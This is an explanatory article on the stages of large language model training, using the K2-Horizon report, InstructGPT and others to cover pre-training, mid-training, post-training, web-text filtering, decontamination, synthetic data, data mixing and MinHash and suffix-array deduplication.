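# How frontier language models are trained in stages: pre-training, long-context extension, fine-tuning and alignment

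## The stages of training and what each one adds

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, gives the model most of its knowledge by training it to predict trillions of words of text. Mid-training continues the same task on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text with much longer documents. Post-training then teaches the model to act as an assistant or agent that answers requests, uses software tools and says when it does not know something.

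Few developers document the whole sequence. One that does is the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, which developed K2-Horizon, a family of six models. The family launched in September with its weights, code, training data and methodology (MBZUAI, 2026). The technical report *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes every stage of training for the family's flagship and largest model.

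### What the model computes

The unit of text is the token, usually a word or part of one. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. A model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (61 in the flagship). Nearly all current models use a design from 2017 called the transformer, whose layers have two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. This allows the vector for "it" to include information about the noun it refers to, forty words back. The second part, a feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately.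 After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Training needs a measure of how wrong those probabilities are. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. Over the last 1,000 steps of pre-training the flagship's loss averaged 0.98. In natural logarithms that corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 38% on the correct token, out of 250,000 candidates. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself supplies the right answer at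 every position, and this is what makes training on trillions of tokens feasible.

In each step the model processes a batch of text, about 34 million tokens for the flagship. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of these moves. A high rate speeds up progress but keeps the weights fluctuating, so developers usually lower it towards the end to let the weights settle. During training they also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A run can resume from a checkpoint after a failure, and the next stage can start from one.

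In a dense model every weight takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of the feed-forward networks with many parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. Most layers of the K2-Horizon flagship have 192 such experts. The router selects eight, and one further expert handles every token. The model's full name, 375B-A23B, records the result: 375 billion parameters in total, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. The attraction is the capacity of a large model at something closer to the computing cost of a small one. The K2 Team could check this fairly directly, because it trained a dense model of 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with under 5 billion active on the same data. The sparse model trailed by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard benchmarks near the end of pre-training. (It also applies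 the expert idea inside attention, so the credit is shared.)

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The flagship's window grew from 8,192 tokens in pre-training, enough for a long magazine article, to 64 times that size, enough for several novels.

### The same prompt before and after

A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model, and it responds to a prompt by continuing it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 trained further to do what users ask. In OpenAI's example, the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests, first "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then others about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT gave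 a one-sentence answer about people going to the moon and sending back pictures.

GPT-3 was doing what it was trained to do here. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses how the prompt would continue "if this was text on a random webpage". On a web page, a line like that could well belong to a list of essay topics. GPT-3's training data presumably included plenty about the moon landing, but the model did not reliably treat a request as something to answer.

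### How the sequence grew

OpenAI trained its first GPT in two stages in 2018. Alec Radford and colleagues pre-trained a transformer on several thousand books, then fine-tuned a separate copy on labelled examples for each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

InstructGPT replaced the collection of copies with one model that follows instructions in general. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to help train it, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them (about 13,000 prompts). They then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer (33,000 prompts). Finally, reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts,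 adjusted the model towards outputs the reward model rated highly (31,000 prompts).

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions, which was closer to the older approach. Against a common baseline, those versions won 27% and 30% of comparisons, while InstructGPT won 73%. The kind of data therefore mattered a good deal, and academic tasks were a poor substitute for the prompts customers wrote. As the paper acknowledges, these figures measure the preferences of a small group of contractors on prompts sent to OpenAI. They do not show that the small model knew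 as much as the large one.

Over the next few years, developers added more training between pre-training and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this middle stage as more next-token prediction on a mix of high-quality general text and specialised material such as mathematics, code and instructions. One motive was that teaching hard subjects only in post-training can damage a model's general abilities. Developers use the term "mid-training" loosely. Microsoft used it for a phase of phi-3.5's training on multilingual and long-document data, while the Allen Institute for AI used it for a phase of OLMo 2's training that had more to do with lowering the learning rate. Two developers' "mid-training" budgets may therefore cover different kinds of training.

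The other large change, in 2025 and 2026, was in the scale of reinforcement learning and the source of the score. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check, such as a known answer or a unit test, can replace the human rater. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 was a well-known early example of this approach. By 2026, training tasks had grown from single problems into long jobs. The K2-Horizon flagship model was trained in sandboxes, with search engines and with simulated users, and a verifier scored the outcome of each attempt.

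### The flagship's stages

The table gives the full sequence for K2-Horizon 375B-A23B. Lengths are in trillions (T) or billions (B) of tokens, in days, or both.

| Stage | Objective | Data | Longest sequence | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, phase 1 | Predict the next token | Web text, code, mathematics, science, multilingual text; much of it synthetic | 8k | 7.05T tokens |
| Pre-training, phase 2 | Same | Same sources, with more web text and more worked reasoning about code | 8k | 8.05T tokens |
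| Mid-training, step 1 | Same | Long documents, reasoning, code, instructions, records of agents at work | 32k | 1.09T tokens |
| Mid-training, step 2 | Same | Same kinds of material | 128k | 0.503T tokens |
| Mid-training, step 3 | Same | Same kinds of material | 512k | 0.117T tokens |
| Mid-training, step 4 | Same | Same kinds of material | 512k | 0.201T tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Score well on the model's own attempts | Tasks in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following | 64k to 128k | 4.7 days |
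| Merging | Combine five specialist models into one | None | n/a | Minutes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitate example task records | Records generated mainly by two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 | 512k | 330B tokens, 8.6 days |

Excluding reinforcement learning, pre-training accounts for 87% of the tokens (15.1 trillion), mid-training for 11% (about 1.9 trillion) and supervised fine-tuning for 2%. Post-training took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning. The 4.7 days count only the longest chain of work, because the K2 Team trained a separate specialist for each of the five domains in parallel. The order of post-training was the reverse of InstructGPT's. The team did reinforcement learning first, tested the merged model, and then used supervised fine-tuning to fix the weaknesses found in testing.

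Scores during training suggest what each stage added. Between the first and last steps of mid-training, the flagship's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, rose only from 89.1% to 89.5%, while its score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 81.3% to 92.5%. So most of the general knowledge was in place early, while skill at long chains of reasoning was still growing. Post-training made the largest difference to agentic work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model completes tasks in a live command-line session, the flagship passed 37.8% of trials after mid-training, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and merging, and 70.2% at release.

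AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, separates knowledge from behaviour more cleanly. Post-training added practically no factual knowledge to the flagship, which answered 23.5% of questions correctly beforehand and 23.0% at release. But the model made up far fewer answers. Its non-hallucination score, which reflects how often a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, rose from 15.1% to 74.7%.

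Post-training may teach a model more than how to present its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the flagship's score doubled over the same period, from 15.9% to 32.0%. Each stage changed the data and other settings together, so the scores show when an ability appeared but not which change caused it.

### Why train in stages at all

Developers train in stages partly because good data is scarce. The K2 Team graded 6.75 trillion tokens of web text for quality, and less than 1 trillion reached the top tier. The material it gathered for mid- and post-training came to 1.17 trillion tokens, about a thirteenth of the flagship's pre-training budget. If that material were spread evenly over the whole run, it would be a small share of the data throughout, and the model would see most of it long before the end. Tu and colleagues report that such data helps more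 when it is concentrated late in training, while the learning rate falls, and that models improve more per token in mid-training than in pre-training.

Training on long sequences takes more compute because attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. All of the flagship's pre-training used short sequences, and the two steps at 512k accounted for fewer than 2% of its pre- and mid-training tokens.

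The moon-landing case shows that a model that already has the knowledge needs little extra training to learn a behaviour. Thirteen thousand demonstrations can teach it that a question calls for an answer, though they could never teach it history, physics and English. OpenAI said InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pre-training, and described the effect as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. A small share can still be a lot of data, though. The flagship's supervised fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, which was also about 2% of its pre-training total but more than the roughly 300 billion GPT-3 saw in its entire pre-training run in 2020.

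Training in stages is also convenient for organisations, because a team can redo fine-tuning from a saved checkpoint without repeating months of earlier work, and different groups can own different stages. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2025) thinks many frontier models are built by such semi-isolated teams, and suspects the division holds back progress. For instance, a pre-training team could consider the behaviour that post-training will try to bring out when it filters text.

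K2-Horizon's training stages already overlap to some extent. Its pre-training corpus includes conversations written out as plain text, and its mid-training data includes records of agents at work from the start. By the end of mid-training, before any post-training, the flagship model satisfied about 92% of the checks on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. That is close to the scores of other developers' finished models. A 2026 "base model" may therefore follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did.

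Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely the leading closed models follow the same sequence, because their makers publish much less. When the K2 Team compared its flagship with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, it had to leave even the closed models' parameter counts blank. Developers who release their weights rarely release the training data and intermediate checkpoints behind them. K2-Horizon has the best-documented pipeline, but its flagship is not the strongest model, scoring about nine points below Claude Sonnet 5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

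## Selecting and filtering text for pre-training

Most pre-training text comes from the web, and developers discard nearly all of what they collect. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI began with 252.6 billion crawled documents and trained on about 3.15 billion of them, roughly one in eighty. Every filter also removes some good text.

A page on the website of a small harbour museum in Cornwall, for example, might explain in 700 words why most coasts have two high tides a day. It might also include an equation, a navigation menu, a cookie notice and the curator's phone number.

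### From a crawl to plain text

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft run their own crawlers. Most open projects start from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that goes back to 2007. Microsoft's crawl for its 2026 model, described in *MAI-Thinking-1*, covered about 1.2 trillion pages. Removing adult, pirated and otherwise unwanted material left 794 billion. Checks against lists of blocked addresses take little compute, so they often come first.

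The saved page is HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, so developers must extract the article from it. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version of each page. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) compared this version with text they extracted from the raw HTML using Trafilatura, an open-source tool. As with each choice in their pipeline, they trained small models that differed only in their data and compared the scores. For each version of the text, they trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on different random samples, using about 28 billion tokens per model, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. The Trafilatura text gave clearly better models than the ready-made text, which kept too many menus and too much boilerplate.

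Trafilatura sometimes loses equations and code, so Microsoft wrote a separate extractor for science pages that converts equations to a standard form and splits the page into sections. A language model then marks each section "keep" or "remove" but cannot add any text. For Wikipedia, Microsoft skipped extraction and trained on the raw markup. The markup is about three times as long, but it gave better results than cleaned versions, which tend to lose things like fact boxes. A general pipeline would probably remove the menu, cookie notice and equation from our museum page.

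### Language identification and rules

Next, a small classifier estimates which language the page is in. Penedo and colleagues kept pages with an English score of at least 0.65. This step can remove more pages than any other. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), only 48% of documents were left after address filtering, extraction and language identification, and language identification removed most of the rest. Many of the removed pages are in other languages, but the labels are also unreliable. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean model, describes Common Crawl's language labels as inaccurate, and the team had to relabel the pages to collect Korean text.

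Language filters can also remove text written in dialect. If the museum quoted local fishermen at length in broad Cornish dialect, its English score could drop below 0.65. The best-known measurement of this problem comes from a cruder filter, used for Google's early web corpus C4, which left out every page containing a word from a list of "bad words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this rule removed 42% of documents that were probably in African American English, against about 6% of those in white American English. Such removals hardly affect average benchmark scores, so to detect them developers have to look at what they removed or measure the model's loss separately on text from each group.

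Rule-based filters then remove pages that do not look like prose. The Olmo team dropped documents that were very short, very long or highly repetitive, had too many symbols or too few letters, or contained common spam phrases. Together with filtering by web address and language, this cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates, covered below, left 9.7 billion.

Simple filtering rules can remove a surprising amount of text. One of C4's rules deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. When Penedo and colleagues tried C4's rules one at a time, this one gave the largest gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The remaining rules together gave a larger gain and removed only about 7%, so the team kept those and left out the punctuation rule.

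Another of C4's rules drops any page containing a curly bracket, a common sign of computer code. But equations in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics, are also full of curly brackets. If the extractor had preserved the museum's equation, this rule might have deleted the whole page. Microsoft reports that generic filters are often too strict with pages containing equations and numbers, and uses different rules for science. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) argues more broadly that rules for whole documents can discard a lot of good text, and that many of them suit only one language or dataset.

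Some developers now have language models write the cleaning rules. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a pipeline for the Ling 2.0 models in which classifiers flag suspicious samples, and a language model identifies the problem and drafts a cleaning rule. Other models merge similar cases into more general rules. Reading the data still helps. The K2 Team built a tool that shows random documents from a corpus, and *K2-Horizon* describes direct inspection as one of the team's most valuable practices.

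### Scoring quality with a classifier

Some pages, such as grammatical advertisements, pass every rule but are still worthless as training text. To catch them, developers train a classifier to recognise good pages. The pages it selects depend on who or what supplies the examples it learns from.

For FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, Llama 3 70B produced the examples by scoring about 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), whose developers used the dataset. A much smaller model then learned to predict those scores, because running the large one over 15 trillion tokens would cost far too much. The Olmo team followed a recipe from a 2024 project called DCLM and trained a fast text classifier to tell examples of good text from ordinary web pages. The good examples were instruction-and-answer data, chatbot conversations and posts from a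 Reddit forum where people explain things simply. "Quality" here means resemblance to a helpful explanation, so the museum page should score well, but a poem or a parish register might not.

Raising the threshold improves the quality of the text but leaves less of it. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu keeps 5.4 trillion tokens with a minimum score of 2 and 1.3 trillion with a minimum of 3.

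Three experiments from 2024 made strict filtering popular and then showed its limits. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each and found that switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In *DataComp-LM*, the paper behind DCLM, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) kept only the top tenth of pages by classifier score. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 64% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens, a record at the time for a model with open training data.

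*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of the training run. For 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens, a small high-quality subset of its data beat DCLM by 5.6 points on MMLU. The full set of 6.3 trillion tokens only matched DCLM, but it had four times as many unique tokens of real text, which made it more useful for long runs, where a small dataset would have to repeat many times. The right filtering threshold therefore depends on the token budget, and a short experiment will tend to favour one that is too strict for a long run. The choice of test also matters, because a classifier that selects textbook-like pages will help on exams but may help less on other tasks.

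Newer pipelines tend to sort pages into grades instead of making a single cut. The K2 Team followed Nemotron-CC in scoring each page with three classifiers and placing each score in one of 20 buckets. A page's grade is its highest bucket, so a high score from one classifier is enough. The Olmo team sorted pages into 24 topics and then ranked them within each topic, which gave 480 groups. Ranking within topics partly protects subjects whose best pages do not read like explanations. Microsoft still discards the bottom 70% of general English pages before sorting the rest.

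### Personal data and test questions

Developers also try to remove personal data, such as the curator's phone number. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, lists this as a standard step for its Common Crawl text, and K2-Horizon reuses that pipeline.

Scanned and uploaded documents are harder to filter for personal details, as the Olmo team found with its academic PDFs. A research paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper was meant for the public. The team therefore used one language model to look for sensitive details on each document's first page, and a smaller one to identify the type of document from its first 5,000 characters. It then removed documents that contained personal details and were of a type not normally meant for publication. These made up 4.9% of the collection.

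Decontamination removes training text that contains benchmark questions. If the museum page quotes an exam question about tides that is also in MMLU, a model may memorize the answer and look more capable than it is. The usual method is to search for runs of words or tokens that the training text shares with a benchmark. For a mathematics dataset that *EngGPT2* uses, the threshold was 13 in a row.

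The K2 Team looked for runs of eight tokens shared between training documents and benchmark questions, and extended each match as far as possible. It then scored the overlap, giving rare phrases more weight and requiring closer matches for short questions, and removed the whole document if the score was 0.85 or higher. The team first counted 88,625 such documents, a tiny share of the corpus. About 85% of the matches came from MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro.

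This method misses paraphrased or translated questions. The team also scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 it reports results on, so anyone who tests K2-Horizon on other benchmarks should check for leakage first. Overlap searches also can't detect training on a test's format. K2-Horizon's pre-training data includes 8.6 million documents that answer instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The team wrote its own prompts but took the types of requirement from IFEval. This training probably contributed to the flagship's high IFEval score before post-training.

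New test questions are the best way to detect leakage, because a contaminated model does worse on them than on the old ones. Microsoft compares base models on test sets it commissioned from vendors and on its own private code. The Olmo team kept four benchmarks aside until release, which protects against the related problem of tuning the data to the tests.

### Filling the gap with synthetic text

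Strict filtering can leave too little text for the planned run. K2-Horizon's flagship would have needed about 15 passes over the top grade of web pages to fill its pre-training budget. The Olmo team avoided repeating any group of data more than about four to seven times, and Microsoft set a limit of eight. Too much repetition can lead a model to memorise text, so Microsoft checks how much of the model's improvement on held-out text from a source comes from tokens it already predicts with near certainty. A large share suggests that the model has memorised that source.

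The K2 Team filled the gap with about 10 trillion tokens of text written by language models. For mathematics, it collected 250 million problems and had two open models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write solutions. It then had many of these rewritten as study guides and dialogues. It had no comparable collection of programming problems, so it had GPT-OSS write 259 million, each from a random combination of a programming concept, a snippet of real code and settings such as difficulty. The team also built a search engine over its collection of web pages. For each of about 6 million questions, it retrieved eight documents and had a model write something based on them, such as a legal memo, a lesson plan or a project schedule. This produced another 3.2 trillion tokens.

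The team did not check most of this text, either by comparing the mathematics solutions with known answers or by running the code. It argues that every token is a separate training example, so a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of reasonable steps, and discarding it would do more harm than keeping its few bad tokens. This is plausible if the errors are random, since random errors tend to cancel out. It is less convincing for errors that one model makes repeatedly, and GPT-OSS wrote a large part of this data. Its output does contain repeated patterns. For example, 73% of its programming tasks ended with "Good luck!", which the team had to remove.

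The team worried most about repetitiveness, which it measured by compressing the text, because repetitive text compresses better. Text from an early version of the pipeline compressed much more than real web pages did, and text from the final version came close to matching them. Compression is a sensible check on wording and structure, but it cannot test whether the content is true.

Microsoft added no text written by language models to the pre-training data for *MAI-Thinking-1*, and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. A detector scored each page for signs of AI writing, and staff then inspected websites and removed those with large amounts of it. The company argues that abilities copied from another model come quickly but are harder to steer and build on later.

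For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek filtered out web pages generated in bulk or from templates to reduce the risk of model collapse, a loss of variety that can occur when models train on the output of other models. Microsoft describes one way to catch such pages. Each page is reduced to its most frequent words before being compared with others, so a thousand calculator pages with different numbers look the same.

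Both approaches to synthetic text can produce a strong model. After reinforcement learning, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 scored 94.5% on the 2026 AIME, so synthetic pre-training text is not necessary for good mathematics. Comparing the models' scores does not establish which approach is better, because Microsoft's model is larger than K2-Horizon's flagship and was trained on twice as many tokens. Microsoft could also be more selective because it had its own crawl, licensed books and journals, and 8.1 trillion tokens of general web text, of which it used only about half. But it had only 300 billion tokens of good mathematics, so it repeated them more than five times on average.

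### Choosing the data mix

The last decision is how much of each source to use. The obvious method is to train small models on different mixes and pick the winner. For *Olmo 3*, the team trained many models with just 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens and a different random mix. It used five times as many models as there were sources to balance. From the results it estimated how each source affected each task, and then calculated the best mix within its limits on repetition. The measure was bits per byte:

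$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{answer})}{\text{number of bytes in the answer}}$$

A lower number of bits per byte is better, and the measure changes smoothly even in models too small to answer anything correctly. The resulting web mix contained far more science and software than the natural proportions. Larger models, with 1 billion parameters, averaged 0.056 bits per byte lower when trained on this mix than on the natural proportions, though they did slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks.

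This method assumes that the best mix for a small model is also the best for a large one, and Microsoft found a case where it was not. It trained two models, each with 23 billion active parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens. One mix had extra science and mathematics, and the other was about half code. The science-heavy mix did better on held-out science text in small models and early in the large run, but the code-heavy mix overtook it halfway through and finished ahead on science. Microsoft suspects the cause was two good but repetitive science sources, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other. A small model could learn a lot from them, but a large one presumably ran out of new things to learn.

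The K2 Team tried to predict such reversals. It compared three mixes, heavy in web text, mathematics, and data resembling supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, respectively. For each mix, it trained 33 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted curves showing how the loss on various kinds of text fell with model size and training length. It then extrapolated the curves to the model sizes it planned to train, assuming 20 trillion training tokens. Using formulas fitted to earlier experiments, it converted the predicted losses into predicted scores on 13 benchmarks.

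| Mix | Web text | Mathematical reasoning | SFT-style data | Measured average score, 1.5B model | Predicted average score, 31B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.8% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| Mathematics-heavy | 24.5% | 23.9% | 8.6% | in between | 56.7 |
| SFT-heavy | 23.0% | 20.0% | 13.1% | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The SFT-heavy mix led at every checkpoint of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, but the formulas predicted that it would come last at every larger size. The team trusted the prediction and based its final mixes on the web-heavy one.

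Microsoft's result makes a reversal like this believable, but the K2 Team's evidence for its own case is weaker. The team extrapolated to a model about 20 times larger than the largest in its experiments and a run 340 times longer than the longest, and did not check the prediction by training the losing mixes at full size. An error may matter little, since the predicted gap between the best and worst mixes is only 2.3 points. The team says its largest gains came from new and varied data, and that tuning the mix mattered less.

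Developers use very different mixes. General web text made up about 15% of Microsoft's training tokens, and code made up 55%. For Olmo 3, web pages made up 76% and code 7%. The categories do not match exactly, because Microsoft counts science pages from the web separately, but the gap is too large for this to be the only reason. A mix can also change during training. *Motif 3* (2026), from the Korean company Motif Technologies, describes a model whose training began with 19 datasets and ended with 57, as the share of science, mathematics and code gradually rose.

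About 70% of Motif 3's training text came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron datasets, which K2-Horizon also uses. Sharing data saves a lot of work, but several models can then inherit the same filtering mistakes.

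## Removing duplicate text

A museum's page on tides will probably appear many times in the collected text. Common Crawl may save it again in each new snapshot, and a tourism site may copy it with different opening hours. Deduplication removes these copies and can greatly shrink a corpus, as it did for Olmo 3.

### What copies do to a model

Duplicate text wastes compute, makes a model more likely to reproduce its training text, and lets test text leak into training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues measured these effects on four datasets in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). In one of them, C4, a 61-word sentence of wedding-design advice starting "by combining fantastic ideas" occurred 61,036 times in the training text and 61 times in the part set aside for testing, even though C4's makers had already removed some duplicates.

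"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the original C4 dataset and on two deduplicated versions. Each model generated 100,000 samples without a prompt, and a token counted as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. After one pass over the data, copied tokens made up 1.9% of the output from the model trained on the original C4, against 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two. Deduplication made the datasets up to 19% smaller, yet models trained on them predicted new text at least as well.

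Test documents can also leak into the training text. In C4, 4.6% of test documents had a near copy there, as did 14.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. Leakage lowers perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Transformer-XL, an older model, had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with a near copy in its training data and 23.6 on the others.

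Later work found that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, according to the literature review in *Merlin* (2026), so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A near copy contributes about 0.8 times as much as an exact one, which is a good reason to remove near copies too. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained and found that deduplication reduced memorisation only for text with up to about 100 copies in the original data. It did not help with more frequent text, presumably because deduplication missed some of the many variants.

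Repetition of parts of a text also matters for memorisation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared passages that small models had memorised during fine-tuning with passages they had learned in a similar way but not memorised. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median overlap with the rest of the fine-tuning data was about 4,700 for memorised passages and 35 for the others.

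### Identical documents

Exact hashing is the method that takes the least compute. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short number, and identical documents always get the same number. A program hashes each document and drops any whose hash it has seen before.

A list of billions of hashes takes a lot of memory, so the K2 Team used a Bloom filter for *K2-V2*. This is a fixed-size table of bits in which each document switches on a few bits. If all of the next document's bits are already on, the program treats it as a duplicate and deletes it. The filter occasionally deletes a document that isn't a duplicate, but it never keeps a true copy. This step reduced the corpus from 48.8 billion to 40.2 billion documents.

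Changing a single comma gives a document a completely different hash, so exact hashing would not catch the tourism site's version of our page. Developers still run it first because it leaves fewer documents for the steps that need more compute. In *Olmo 3*, exact hashing left 12.7 billion documents, and the search for near copies then removed 24% of those.

### Near copies

The standard method for near copies is MinHash, which dates from 1997. It treats a document as a set of short overlapping word sequences, often five words long. The similarity of two documents $A$ and $B$ is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

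$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A 700-word page has 696 five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle breaks five of them, so about twenty scattered changes lower the similarity to 0.75.

The 12.7 billion documents form about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs, too many to compute $s$ for each one. MinHash instead gives each document a short signature. It applies a hash function to all the document's sequences and keeps only the smallest result, then repeats this with other hash functions. For any two documents, the sequence with the smallest hash is equally likely to be any sequence in their union. The two minimums agree exactly when both documents contain that sequence, so they agree with probability $s$.

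The second part, locality-sensitive hashing, finds likely matches without comparing all the signatures. Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions for FineWeb and divided the results into 14 bands of 8. Two documents match if they agree on all 8 numbers in at least one band, which a program can find by sorting documents into buckets. They agree on a given band with probability $s^8$ and fail to agree on any of the 14 with probability $(1-s^8)^{14}$, so

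$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

For $s = 0.75$, $s^8$ is about 0.10. The chance of missing all 14 bands is $0.90^{14}$, or about 23%, so the chance of a match is about 77%.

The choice of bands determines which mistakes are common. The table shows the probability of a match for several settings. The first three use the same 112 hashes.

| Bands × hashes per band | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.8 |
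|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 4 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 14 × 8 (FineWeb) | 5% | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 7 × 16 | 0.01% | 2% | 7% | 18% |
| 450 × 20 (RefinedWeb) | 0.04% | 30% | 76% | 99.5% |

With many short bands, the method usually matches documents that share only half their sequences, so it deletes a lot of distinct text. With a few long bands, it misses most near copies. A sharp cut-off takes far more hashes, and RefinedWeb used 9,000 per document. (*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* gives 20 bands of 450, but these numbers are probably reversed, since that setting would catch only a fifth of pairs that are 99% similar.) Penedo and colleagues thought saving compute was worth a less sharp cut-off.

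Another way to reduce false matches is to check each candidate pair. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a multilingual pipeline that also uses 14 bands of 8, but then estimates similarity from the full signatures and treats only pairs at 0.8 or above as matches. Lee and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one document into the other. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers use a similar check but accept some false matches for speed. Such checks cannot recover pairs that the bands missed.

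The last step groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one document from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three usually go into one cluster, even if A and C are not very similar.

MinHash compares only wording. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a report on a corpus of pre-1918 Polish texts, notes that MinHash cannot match a clean transcription of a book with a machine-read scan in the old spelling. MinHash also misses a short document inside a long one. If a 2,000-word tourist guide included our whole museum page, the similarity would be only about 0.35, and MinHash with FineWeb's settings would catch the pair about 0.3% of the time.

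### Repeated passages

Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find passages shared by otherwise different documents. They joined all the documents into one long sequence and sorted its suffixes, the stretches that run from each position to the end. For "banana" the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that begin with the same text are next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" are here, so one scan through the list finds every repeat. The team removed repeats of at least 50 tokens. These repeats covered 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% in RealNews.

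A suffix array for trillions of tokens is too expensive to build in one piece, so developers split the corpus into shards (56 for Olmo 3) and never compare text in different shards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked out what this does. Suppose the program deletes a passage wherever it occurs more than once in a shard. If a passage has $C$ copies spread at random over $N$ shards, the expected share of copies that survive is

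$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

With $N$ at about 33, 97% of the copies remain on average for a passage with two copies, 56% for one with 20, and 5% for one with 100. This is arguably sensible, since the most frequent passages are mostly menus, licences and advertisements, while those with a few copies include quotations and ordinary prose. But these rates are accidental and change with the number of shards.

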